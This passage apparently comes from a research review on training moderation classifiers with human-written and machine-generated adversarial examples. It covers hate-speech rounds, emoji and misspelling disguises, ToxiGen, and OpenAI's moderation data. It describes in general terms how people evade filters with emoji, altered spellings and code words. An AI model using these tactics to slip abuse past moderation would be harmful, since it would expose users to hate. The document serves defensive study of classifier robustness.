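The fooling rate halved, but after round 2 the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The miss rate on hateful entries was slightly higher in round 4 than in round 2. But the annotators were becoming more skilled and writing more implicit hate, which is harder to detect, so the model may still have been improving.

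Testing every model on the same entries avoids that problem. The next table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Human attacks in training | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on human attacks helped against later human attacks, but nearly all of the gain came from round 2. Adding it raised the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points each. Adding round 1 had raised neither score, and adding round 3 raised the round 4 score by only about 1 point. Round 2 was the first to include the paired edits that make up half of rounds 3 and 4, so part of the gain may come from learning to handle such pairs, which ordinary users have no reason to post.

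A model can overfit to human writers much as it can to a generator. After round 2, Vidgen and colleagues' model did well when every annotator's entries appeared in both the training and test data, but much worse when the researchers held out some annotators' entries. Some annotators had been reusing a sentence and changing the group it named. The researchers banned such templates and took about half of each test set from annotators with no entries in the training data.

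Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds. HateCheck targets many of the weaknesses on the annotators' list in round 2, so it was not a fully independent test. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for LFTW-RoBERTa, a classifier from the same project. Its F1 on four other hate speech datasets ranged from 66.7 to 82.3 and averaged 75, compared with 78.5 for another RoBERTa classifier. Its best score was on a dataset that was part of its original training data. Differing definitions of hate probably account for some of the errors.

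### Three rounds of emoji

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the project with a model trained on all four rounds. Ten annotators spent three weeks writing entries that contained emoji, for instance in place of a threatening verb or the name of a group. The fooling rate, which had fallen to 28%, rose to more than 60%. Training on more than 40,000 entries from the earlier rounds had given the model little protection against this kind of disguise, which was rare in those entries.

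After one round of retraining on about 2,000 emoji entries, the model's F1 on the emoji test sets rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while its F1 on text without emoji hardly changed. The next two rounds brought no further gain. Kirk and colleagues also built a set of short test sentences based partly on a study of real tweets. Before emoji training, the model caught only 3% of the hateful sentences in which emoji replaced both the group's name and either the verb or the insult. After emoji training, it caught between 70% and 79%.

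The model still relied on some shortcuts after retraining. After the first emoji round, it flagged 55% of neutral sentences such as "My new manager is" followed by the name of a group. The plateau after that round may mean that the model had learned most of what it could from emoji entries, but Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can also run out of ideas and start writing simpler or less realistic examples.

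### How far the benefit of human attacks extends

Training on human attacks can make a model worse on other material. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers either to write questions that would fool a live model or to write questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of outside datasets.

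*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more rounds would help. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a given text. Separate groups of workers wrote examples for 20 rounds, either without a model, against a model that never changed, or against a model retrained after every round. Researchers wrote the test examples without a model.

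For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the most accurate model was the one trained on attacks against a continually retrained model, and it made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples. The benefit of training on such attacks may therefore take more than a few rounds to appear. But all the examples concerned the same ten passages, and on two outside datasets none of the three methods did noticeably better than the starting model.

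### Two ways to imitate human attacks

Human attacks are expensive to collect, so a generator that could multiply them would be valuable. Sinha and colleagues built two such generators and tested them on Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech rounds and on ANLI, a three-round collection of human attacks on language inference models. Their classifier was BERT-Large, and both generators used T5, a language model about as good as BERT-Large at both tasks, so any improvement was unlikely to come from a more capable model's knowledge.

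The first method, direct imitation, trains T5 to complete each human attack, given its first part and the correct label. For hate speech, the first part is half of the entry. For language inference, it is the given text, and T5 must write the attacker's sentence about it. T5 then writes many new completions, and the classifier trains on the resulting examples, each with the label that T5 was given.

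The second method, steered imitation, aims to produce fewer mislabelled cases.

1. Train T5 on the human attacks both to reconstruct the missing part and to predict the label.
2. Freeze T5 and train a very small classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. Have T5 write one word, then calculate

   loss = label loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The label loss is low when the small classifier predicts the intended label, and the reconstruction loss is low when the text stays close to the human attack. λ sets the balance between them. The method adjusts T5 in ten small steps to reduce the loss, generates the next word, and repeats this until the sentence is complete. It then restores T5 to its earlier state for the next attack.

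Steered imitation mostly recombined phrases. For example, it merged an attack about the population of Nassau County with one about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

### Results on language inference

The researchers trained on round 1 of ANLI and held out rounds 2 and 3 as later attacks. Each row after the first adds one kind of generated case to the 16,946 human attacks from round 1.

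| Added to the human attacks | Round 1 (current) | Round 2 (later) | Round 3 (later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack, another word-swapping program | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Steered imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of round 1 attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
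| Steered imitation of round 1 attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on generated imitations of human attacks raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Training on imitations of ordinary examples, made with the same two methods, raised it much less, so the benefit depended on having human attacks to imitate.

The gains look larger than they are because the original model started at or below chance on the later rounds. The task has three possible labels, so guessing scores about 33%. A model can score below that when the examples were chosen because they fooled similar models. The best results were about 10 points above chance on round 2 and 7 on round 3, and the model still got more than half of the later attacks wrong.

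In a further experiment, the classifier started above chance. After training on human attacks from rounds 1 and 2, it had an accuracy of 38.4% on round 3. Adding steered imitations of those attacks to the training data raised this to 42.8%. This 4.4-point gain is better evidence of transfer than the larger gains from a below-chance start.

In the same experiment, adding the 45,460 real attacks from round 2 raised accuracy on round 3 from 29.4% to 38.4%. Adding imitations based only on round 1 raised it to about 40%, which suggests that they helped this classifier at least as much as a new round of human-written attacks.

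Retraining made the model worse at ordinary language inference. On SNLI, a standard dataset, accuracy fell from 90% to 82% after training on human-written attacks and to about 75% after adding imitations. On MNLI, another standard dataset, it fell from 86% to 77% and then to 66–69%. A moderation model that lost this much accuracy on ordinary posts would be hard to use.

The fall from 44.1% to 24.1% on round 1 after training on TextFooler's cases is weak evidence that synonym swaps as such are harmful. The same classifier's accuracy was 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it must have learned to choose wrong labels systematically. Mislabelled training cases might explain this, since only 51% of a sample of TextFooler's cases had correct labels, but an error in running the experiment might also explain it.

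### How many human attacks the generator needs

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks used to train the direct-imitation generator. With 1,024 attacks, accuracy was 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3, both above the starting figures. With 500, it was 30.8% and 32.6%, so any gain had disappeared on one round and left accuracy below chance on the other. With 100, accuracy was below the starting figures on both rounds.

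The classifier in these tests had already trained on all 16,946 human attacks, and only the generator received fewer, so the results do not mean that a developer needs only 1,000. Accuracy on the current round also stayed below its starting point until the generator had about 8,000 attacks to learn from.

The number of generated cases may also matter, but the published figures conflict. The same results on the full set of human attacks are reported once for 10,000 generated cases and once for 850,000. In the second set of figures, 10,000 cases gave no gain on round 2.

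### Results on hate speech

The hate speech experiment is closer to moderation, but its results are much weaker. The classifier was trained on rounds 1 and 2 of Vidgen and colleagues' data, and the generators imitated round 2. The scores are AUC values.

| Added to the human attacks | Round 2 (current) | Round 3 (later) | Round 4 (later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
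| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Steered imitation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Direct imitation gave the largest gain on the current round and none on the later ones, which is consistent with overfitting to the current round's attacks. Steered imitation gained 0.02 on each later round, but this is about one standard error over three training runs and could easily be due to chance.

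The paired edits in the data may be part of why direct imitation failed. Each original entry had a near-copy with the opposite label, and T5 often wrote text that resembled the near-copy but kept the original's label. In round 2, this text could still teach the classifier which phrases the annotators were using. In rounds 3 and 4, the annotators drew on real hateful content and used different material.

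Sinha and colleagues do not report recall at a fixed false positive rate for this experiment. A rise of 0.02 in AUC could come from thresholds that no platform would use.

### Choosing a generator in advance

Developers would like to know whether a generator is useful without waiting for new attacks, but three common measures of quality did not identify the best generators in the language inference experiment.

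| Generator | Correct labels in a sample of 100 | Success against the classifier trained on round 1 | Accuracy on round 2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| Steered imitation | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

TextFooler's cases fooled the classifier most often but were the least useful for training. They also had more correct labels than direct imitation's cases and more closely resembled the round 2 attacks, so neither label accuracy nor similarity to later attacks was a better guide to usefulness. TextFooler changes only a few words of each human attack, so its output resembles other human attacks.

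Because there are so few generators to compare, this shows only that the three measures can be misleading. None of their correlations with later accuracy was statistically significant, including one of −0.98 between attack success and accuracy on round 1. Correct labels may still matter when comparing versions of the same generator.

### Later experiments with language models

In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger generator, Llama 4 Scout, and found some evidence that correct labels help. They showed it ordinary language inference examples, had it write new ones, and kept those that fooled a RoBERTa model. In one version, they also required three other language models to agree on the label. RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI rose from 75.0% to 78.9% without the agreement check and to 81.0% with it. Adding other training data instead raised accuracy to 77.1%, so part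 of the gain may come from having more examples.

This result seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues' finding that imitating ordinary examples barely helps. But the models' starting accuracies differ so much that the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Before retraining, Kazoom and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 75% on ANLI and 55% on the ordinary dataset MultiNLI (MNLI). Sinha and colleagues' BERT-Large scored 21% on the first round of ANLI and 86% on MNLI before it trained on any attacks.

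For hate speech, Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write remarks in the voices of varied characters, some of them inferred from posts on the forum 4chan. Training on these remarks raised LFTW-RoBERTa's average F1 on the four outside datasets from about 75 to 78.1. This suggests that generated text can improve a model already trained on human attacks. But language models also wrote one of the four datasets, and the experiment was not designed to measure evasion.

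### New attacks on the retrained model

Sinha and colleagues used only existing attacks, but an attacker facing the retrained classifier might have found weaknesses that retraining introduced. In an earlier question-answering experiment, reported in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), people did attack the retrained models.

Its generator learned to write questions partly from the human attacks collected for *Beat the AI*. The researchers trained one RoBERTa model on human-written questions alone and another on those plus 314,811 generated ones. They then randomly assigned workers to attack one of several models without telling them which one. Workers earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each valid question the model got wrong.

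Workers fooled the model trained without generated questions 17.6% of the time and the model trained with them 8.8% of the time. On fixed sets of human attacks, adding the generated questions had raised F1 by only 2 to 5 points, so the fixed tests may have understated the benefit. Adding another 1.5 million generated questions made almost no difference on the fixed tests, but workers fooled the resulting model 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% before.

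This is stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, but it comes from a task where the model finds answers in Wikipedia passages. Each worker could submit at most 50 questions, so workers had limited time to learn the model's weaknesses.

### Paid attackers and real evaders

The people who write these attacks have different aims from people evading moderation. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour to fool a classifier while following a definition of hate. Someone posting abuse wants a particular audience to understand it and may also want to keep an account open. An annotator can succeed with an entry that fools the model even if no real audience would understand it.

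Checking the labels also excludes some of the most effective evasion, because other annotators had to agree that an entry was hateful, which is hard when it depends on a code word known only within one community. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier research showing that real attackers learn from one another's successes, as users of such code words do. Vidgen and colleagues brought their annotators' entries closer to real evasion by sending them to hateful forums for ideas, but the annotators still had to write entries that would fool the model and that other annotators would recognize as hateful.

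In other ways, paid attackers are harder to stop than ordinary users. They see the model's decision immediately and can try again without risking a ban, whereas a user may not know whether a post failed because of a filter, a human moderator or a lack of interest. A model's miss rate could therefore be higher or lower on paid attacks than on real evasion.

False alarm rates on these collections are also a poor guide to false alarm rates in actual use. More than half of Vidgen and colleagues' entries are hateful, and many of the harmless ones were included because they resemble hate. *HateDay* (2024) compared standard academic datasets with a sample representative of one day on Twitter, and found that those datasets greatly overstated how well hate speech detectors worked on the platform.

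## Tests on evasive and implicit content found online

An ideal test of transfer would collect posts that users had disguised to get past a filter, and compare a moderation model's results on them before and after training on generated cases. Some of the closest studies take real disguises but use a program to insert them into other people's comments. Others use unaltered posts, but most of those posts are implicit or openly offensive rather than disguised.

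### Real misspellings in other people's comments

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, built ANTHRO, a generator that disguises words using only spellings that people have used. They extracted more than 600,000 such spellings from about 18 million texts in nine collections chosen for their offensive language. ANTHRO converts each word to a code for its sound, treating look-alikes such as 0 and O as the same character. Two words count as variants if they share a code and differ by only a few single-character edits. "Dirty" and "dirrrty", for example, share the code DI630 and are two edits apart.

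This procedure uses only sound and spelling, so it can't distinguish evasion from typing errors or from emphasis, as in "Hi-Larious". It can even treat unrelated words, such as "maim" and "mam", as variants of each other (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023, *NoisyHate*).

Le and colleagues also checked how many program-generated disguises appear in real text. They generated every disguise that several programs could produce for about 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million online news comments. Only 7.1% of TextBugger's disguises and 0.3% of DeepWordBug's appeared there, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's. But these are shares of each program's output, not of real evasion. TextBugger produced so many disguises that about 11,000 matched real spellings, against about 16,000 for ANTHRO. A program whose output is mostly unrealistic can therefore still cover many of the spellings people use.

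For retraining, the researchers extracted a second set of spellings from 34 million news comments that were not in the original nine collections. They fine-tuned BERT on a mix of ordinary and disguised texts, then ran ANTHRO as a search attack against the retrained model. The attack's average success rate across three test sets fell from 75% to 35%.

The training and test spellings came from separate texts, but the same mining method selected both. The news comments used for retraining also appear to be the ones that contained 55.7% of ANTHRO's disguises for offensive words. The retrained model may therefore have already seen many of the test spellings. The result is still useful to a platform, because its users repeat one another's spellings, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

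Retraining gave weaker protection against disguises from another source. When the attack could also use TextBugger's invented misspellings, retraining lowered its success rate only from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. Le and colleagues also tried a classifier that read only the sound codes, which in effect tailored it to ANTHRO's disguises. ANTHRO's attacks succeeded against it at most 15% of the time, but the combined attack succeeded 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying.

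Le and colleagues also used ANTHRO's spellings to disguise randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments. With half the words disguised, the score of Google's Perspective filter fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while the retrained BERT's score hardly changed. The researchers call this score precision, but all the comments were toxic, so it is presumably the share each model caught. A model that had learned to flag any odd spelling would also have scored well.

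### One altered word per comment

NoisyHate is a test set of 1,339 toxic comments, each with one word in a disguised spelling. Ye and colleagues started from a large public collection of comments and removed emoji, special characters and every comment that contained a non-standard word. This step discarded many comments whose writers may have disguised words themselves. A program then found the word that most affected a BERT classifier's score and replaced it with a variant that ANTHRO had mined.

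Crowd workers judged whether each new spelling could replace the original word and evade detection. The evidence of intent therefore comes from the workers' opinions of the spellings rather than from information about the people who first used them. The workers' instructions also listed visual emphasis and memes as purposes of altered spelling, so the test set isn't limited to evasion.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed 18.6% of the original comments and 32.8% of the altered ones. A BERT classifier missed 44.3% of the altered comments, compared with at most 18.6% of the originals. BERT may have been at a disadvantage, since the program had used a BERT model when choosing which words to alter.

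By 2022, Google's Perspective filter had improved at detecting disguised insults from earlier research. A comment containing "idiiot" scored 0.20 in an earlier study and 0.88 in 2022, and the score for one containing "mo.ron" rose from 0.13 to 0.86. Researchers had published these examples because they fooled the old version, so the higher scores don't show that Google had trained the filter on such cases.

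Ye and colleagues found that real evasive spellings still caused errors in 2023. They did not retrain any model, so their results don't show whether training on generated examples would have helped.

### From generated statements to real posts

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022) tested whether training on generated statements helps classifiers detect toxicity in posts written by real users. The study used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with prompts meant to make half of them toxic and half harmless. More than 98% of the statements contained no profanity or slurs, so a classifier could not rely on offensive words to detect the toxic ones.

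For about 14,000 of the statements, the generator worked against a classifier. A method called ALICE scored each possible next word as follows:

score = ½ log p(word, given the text so far) + ½ log p(wrong label, given the text with that word)

The first term favours fluent text, and the second favours words that make the classifier misjudge the statement. With a toxic prompt, for example, the second term favours words that make the classifier more confident that the text is harmless. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive text.

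Hartvigsen and colleagues then fine-tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on equal numbers of statements made with and without ALICE. The table shows the AUC on four test sets.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (online posts) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
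| Vidgen and colleagues' human attacks | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Training on generated statements improved detection on every human-written dataset. On the two sets of online posts, AUC rose by an average of 0.08, about a fifth of the average rise on ToxiGen's own test set. Even the retrained models ranked a toxic online post above a harmless one only about two times in three, though they rarely made mistakes on generated statements.

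The gains on the Implicit Hate Corpus, which consists of tweets, are better evidence of transfer to a new source than results on Social Bias Frames. The GPT-3 prompts used to generate the training data contained toxic sentences from Reddit and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and Social Bias Frames includes posts from both sites. Neither set tests evasion directly, because people also write implicit insults where there is no filter to evade.

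Attacking the classifier during generation made no clear difference to how well the trained models performed on human-written statements. Models trained only on ALICE's statements and models trained on the same number of ordinary generated statements both had an average AUC of 0.61 on the three human-written sets. Combining the two kinds usually gave the best results, but it also doubled the amount of training data.

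Inaccurate labels may have reduced ALICE's advantage. In a small comparison of statements generated from toxic prompts, annotators agreed that 68% of those generated without ALICE were toxic, but only 40% of those generated with it. Hartvigsen and colleagues nevertheless gave each training statement its prompt's label.

### Generated text or more of the same

ToxiGen's results don't show whether the models needed new text or just more training. Casula and Tonelli (2023) tested this in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* by comparing generated posts with repeated copies of real ones as training data.

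The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 or 2,000 real posts from one of four datasets, then used it to generate 6,000 new posts. They discarded any generated post for which a classifier trained on the real posts predicted a label other than the intended one, and added 2,000 of the rest to the training data. For comparison, they instead added 2,000 real posts repeated at random. The table gives RoBERTa's macro-F1, averaged over the 12 combinations in which the training and test posts came from different datasets. The last column shows results with a separate generator for each label.

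| Real posts in training | Real posts only | With repeated posts | With generated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67.5 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| 2,000 | 72.9 | 72.3 | 72.8 |

With 500 real posts, adding generated text raised the average by 3.6 points, but repeating the real posts helped just as much. With 2,000 real posts, neither method helped. The small models had probably been trained too little, which either method would correct. The gain at 500 posts is therefore not evidence that the generated text taught the model something new.

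Both methods also made models that started from 500 real posts worse at recognising harmless uses of slurs, such as reclaimed ones, and better at detecting hate that contained slurs. Casula and Tonelli take this as a sign that the models were relying more on particular words. Relying on particular words can raise scores on several datasets, because the same slurs appear in all of them, but it would not help a model detect a disguised slur.

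These results conflict with ToxiGen's less than they seem to. Casula and Tonelli discarded generated posts when the existing classifier disagreed with their labels, but those are the cases that adversarial retraining uses. Their generator had learned from at most 2,000 posts, whereas Hartvigsen and colleagues used a much larger model with carefully chosen examples. HateBERT also performed close to chance on implicit hate before the added training, so it had more room to improve. But Hartvigsen and colleagues did not compare their statements with the same amount of additional real data, so their results don't show how much of the gain depended on the data being generated.

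Other experiments support the idea that generated text helps most when real examples are scarce. *Text generation for dataset augmentation in security classification tasks* (2023) replaced offensive tweets in a training set with text from GPT-3. This worked better than removing the tweets without replacing them, especially when fewer than 10% of the real offensive tweets remained. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Casula and Tonelli report F1 gains of more than 10% for hate based on origin, religion or disability. But in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), they found that results varied greatly between target groups and that simpler ways of adding data could do better than advanced language models.

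Generated text might help because real evasive posts are nearly always scarce. A developer who has a few hundred real posts should first check whether repeating them in the training data works as well as adding generated ones.

*Cross-Linguistic Offensive Language Detection* (2023) compared generated text with new human labels in an experiment on comments in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. A multilingual model had an F1 of 71.2 without additional data, 72.2 with text from ChatGPT and 73.3 with 5,000 newly labelled items. The differences are small but favour new real examples.

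Newer generators can produce larger gains. Zhang and colleagues generated remarks in the voices of varied characters, which also improved a model trained on human attacks. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on 67,000 of these remarks, its average F1 on four outside datasets rose from 70.7 to 78.4. Other researchers have rewritten real posts instead of inventing new ones. In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) found that a classifier trained on rewritten posts did about as well as one trained on the originals, and sometimes better, and seemed to perform better on other datasets. None of these experiments measured detection of disguised posts separately, so the gains could have come entirely from plainly worded ones.

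### Small edits that should change the label

A generator can make small edits to a real post so that the correct label changes, rather than inventing a whole post. A model trained on pairs of original and edited posts has to learn what makes one version harmful and the other harmless, since most of the wording is the same. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared edits by people with edits by the language models ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice.

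The hate speech experiments reused edits by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators. Each RoBERTa model was trained on the same amount of data, half original text and half edited, and tested on four other hate speech datasets, including posts from Reddit and Gab, and on HateCheck. Human edits gave the best results on average, followed closely by ChatGPT's. Edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

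The main problem with the machine edits was that many left the correct label unchanged. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is just as sexist but went into the training data as harmless. Sen and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 70% of the machine edits for hate speech had the wrong label. For ChatGPT's edits, the share was 42% on hate speech and 14% on sexism.

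Wrong labels don't always prevent a gain, since ChatGPT's edits were still useful and ToxiGen improved classifiers despite its own doubtful labels. They may do more damage when the generated text is nearly identical to a real post, because the model is then trained on almost the same sentence with opposite labels. ChatGPT changed about 14 words per hate speech example, compared with about 3 for Flan-T5 and 7 for people. Its larger changes may have made its errors less harmful, though the study did not test this.

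*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used generated posts to break another misleading association, between particular targets and particular kinds of abuse, which stereotypes often create in real data. Balancing the combinations of targets and abuse in the generated posts improved detection of unfamiliar expressions of hate without making the model worse on familiar data. The researchers checked the meaning and label of their test posts by hand, but this does not establish that an evader would write them.

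### Near misses in advertisements

Advertisers who break a platform's rules have a financial reason to disguise the violation, so advertisements are a better source of deliberate evasion than most collections of abuse. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used real advertisements and a set of toxic comments. Its generator makes harmless near misses in three steps, rather than imitating evasion.

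1. Several language models identify the words that break the policy, and the method uses the words they agree on.
2. A language model rewrites those words so that the text complies with the policy.
3. A further check keeps the rewritten text only if its label has really changed from violating to compliant.

Suppose an advertisement promises that a pill cures diabetes. A near miss might keep the pill, the price and the sales language but remove the claim of a cure. A model trained on both can't rely on words that often accompany violations, and an evader can't lower an advertisement's score as easily by adding harmless phrases.

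The largest gain was 6.3 points of PRAUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) against recall. False alarms lower PRAUC, but it averages over thresholds, so the gain at a false positive rate a platform could accept is unknown.

The benefit of adding generated text peaked at a different ratio of generated to real examples for each task, so a ratio that works for advertisements may be wrong for comments. Developers need to test on real examples to find the best ratio, because a test on generated near misses would tend to favour adding more of them.

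### Real and AI-made images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on both real and AI-made images. The researchers labelled about 10,000 images as safe or unsafe, half from web pages and half from a gallery of AI-made pictures. One classifier, MultiHeaded, was trained only on AI-made images. Its F1 score was 0.73 on AI-made images and 0.49 on real ones. For violence, the scores were 0.53 and 0.25.

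Classifiers trained on real images did worse on AI-made ones. On sexual images, NSFW_Detector's F1 score was 0.78 for real images and 0.68 for AI-made ones, and NudeNet's was 0.65 and 0.60. Many of the AI-made images they misjudged had an artistic style or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused errors, Qu and colleagues took real unsafe images that the classifiers had judged correctly and made versions that looked like oil paintings or had a grid layout. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger.

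The image source does not explain the whole difference for MultiHeaded. Two general-purpose models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, also did better on the AI-made images, which may have been easier for some classifiers. Still, a developer who tested MultiHeaded only on AI-made images would have greatly overestimated its performance on real ones.

Training on both real and AI-made images gave better results. A version of LLaVA fine-tuned on the labelled images had an F1 of 0.85 on real images and 0.79 on AI-made ones, across six test sets. These scores don't isolate the effect of the AI-made images, since the training data also included thousands of real ones.

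Qu and colleagues did not look for images that people had disguised to evade moderation. The 240 disguised images behind Wang and colleagues' OASIS rules would better test whether a model detects such evasion.

### Posts that nobody finds

Every collection of real evasive content leaves out posts that its collectors could not find. Researchers usually start with a search term, a user report or an existing filter's score, and each method works better for some disguises than for others.

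The choice of search terms alone can change what a collection seems to show. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le and colleagues searched Twitter for posts about "democrats" and found that 67% were negative in tone. When they added altered spellings, the share rose to 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%. Adding spellings finds more posts, but only those with variants that somebody has already listed. ANTHRO can add variants that sound alike, but it cannot connect "unalive" with "kill".

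Filters introduce a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues used only those 4chan posts that Perspective had given a high score for attacking an identity group, so no character could come from a post that evaded Perspective. The generated remarks may therefore reproduce the kinds of hate that an existing filter recognises.

User reports also produce a biased sample. MTTM's sample, for example, included spam texts that phone users had reported. Code words known only to a small community are unlikely to be reported, because the people who understand them are often the intended readers. Code words also change, so a list of search terms goes out of date.

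The direction of the bias depends on the source of the posts. Posts still visible on a platform include a disproportionate number that got past its filter, because the platform has removed many of the others. A log of removed posts includes a disproportionate number that the filter caught. The same model could therefore have a high miss rate on one collection and a low one on the other.

The effect on a test can be calculated. If nᵢ is the number of posts that use disguise i, fᵢ the share of them that the collectors find, and mᵢ the model's miss rate on them, then

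measured miss rate = Σ (nᵢ × fᵢ × mᵢ) ÷ Σ (nᵢ × fᵢ)

Suppose 600 evasive posts use altered spellings and 400 use code words, and a model misses 60% of each. Retraining on generated misspellings lowers the miss rate to 10% for altered spellings but leaves it at 60% for code words. If the test set is built with a search that finds half of the altered spellings but only 5% of the code words, it contains 300 posts with altered spellings and 20 with code words. The measured miss rate then falls from 60% to 13%, while the true rate falls only to 30%. The test exaggerates the gain, even though every post in it is real, because the search mostly finds the same kind of disguise that the generator produces.

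Weighting each found post by 1 ÷ fᵢ would correct the result if the collectors knew fᵢ, but they can't estimate it for disguises they have never seen. Annotating a random sample of all posts avoids the problem of search terms but requires a lot of reading. If 0.2% of posts were harmful and evasive, annotators would have to read about 50,000 posts to find 100 of them, and they would still overlook any code words they didn't understand.

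## Evidence from systems in use

Evasive content passes through the servers of those who operate moderation systems, so they don't need to search for it. They can also run two versions of a model on the same traffic and compare the results. But they publish few such comparisons, and most cover harmful content in general rather than evasive content.

### Generated examples on OpenAI's traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation model. Models that OpenAI trained on public datasets did poorly on production traffic, the text its customers were sending. Public examples were usually short and came from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while production texts were much longer and often included sample answers for the language model to imitate. Harmful content was also rare. Only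 0.04% of sampled prompts included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, so random sampling would find few examples of either.

The researchers used synthetic text to fill some of the gaps in their training data. GPT-3 wrote the first examples of self-harm, for which public data was hard to find, and later wrote more examples of other rare categories. The researchers also used synthetic text to correct shortcuts the model had learned. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so they filled insulting templates with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless.

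They also tried domain-adversarial training, in which the moderation model learns features that don't reveal whether a text is public or from production. This method requires production texts but no labels for them. Fomin later applied a version of it to guard datasets with little success.

The table shows PRAUC (a summary of precision and recall) averaged over eight categories of harm, calculated from the published scores on production traffic. The second row adds the synthetic examples.

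| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Public, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Public and synthetic, plus 60,000 production examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With ordinary training, the synthetic examples raised the average score by 0.07. Scores improved in seven of the eight categories, most of all for sexual content involving minors, but the score for graphic violence fell from 0.17 to 0.09. With domain-adversarial training, the synthetic examples made no difference to the average. Unlabelled production text helped more than the synthetic examples did, and adding the synthetic examples to it brought no further improvement.

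With ordinary training, adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised the average score by 0.26, more than three times the gain from a slightly larger number of synthetic ones. For self-harm, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.09 with synthetic examples, then to 0.62 when production examples were added. Markov and colleagues did not report a model trained on public and production examples alone, so the table can't show whether the synthetic examples were still useful once real ones were available. In a separate experiment, adding generated text made the model worse. They had generated twice as much text as they had labelled data and taken each label from the prompt, as Hartvigsen and colleagues did for ToxiGen.

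The scores for rare categories may be unreliable. The validation set contained about 5,500 production texts. At the rates given above, a random sample of that size would include about two texts on self-harm and one hateful threat. Either the researchers chose the set to include a higher share of harmful content than normal traffic, or some scores depend on only a few texts.

Markov and colleagues' experiment shows that generated text can improve a moderation model on production traffic, but it isn't evidence about evasion, because they designed the synthetic examples to cover rare categories and reduce bias. They write that their model was "not strong at handling typos and adversarial inputs" and leave that problem to future work.

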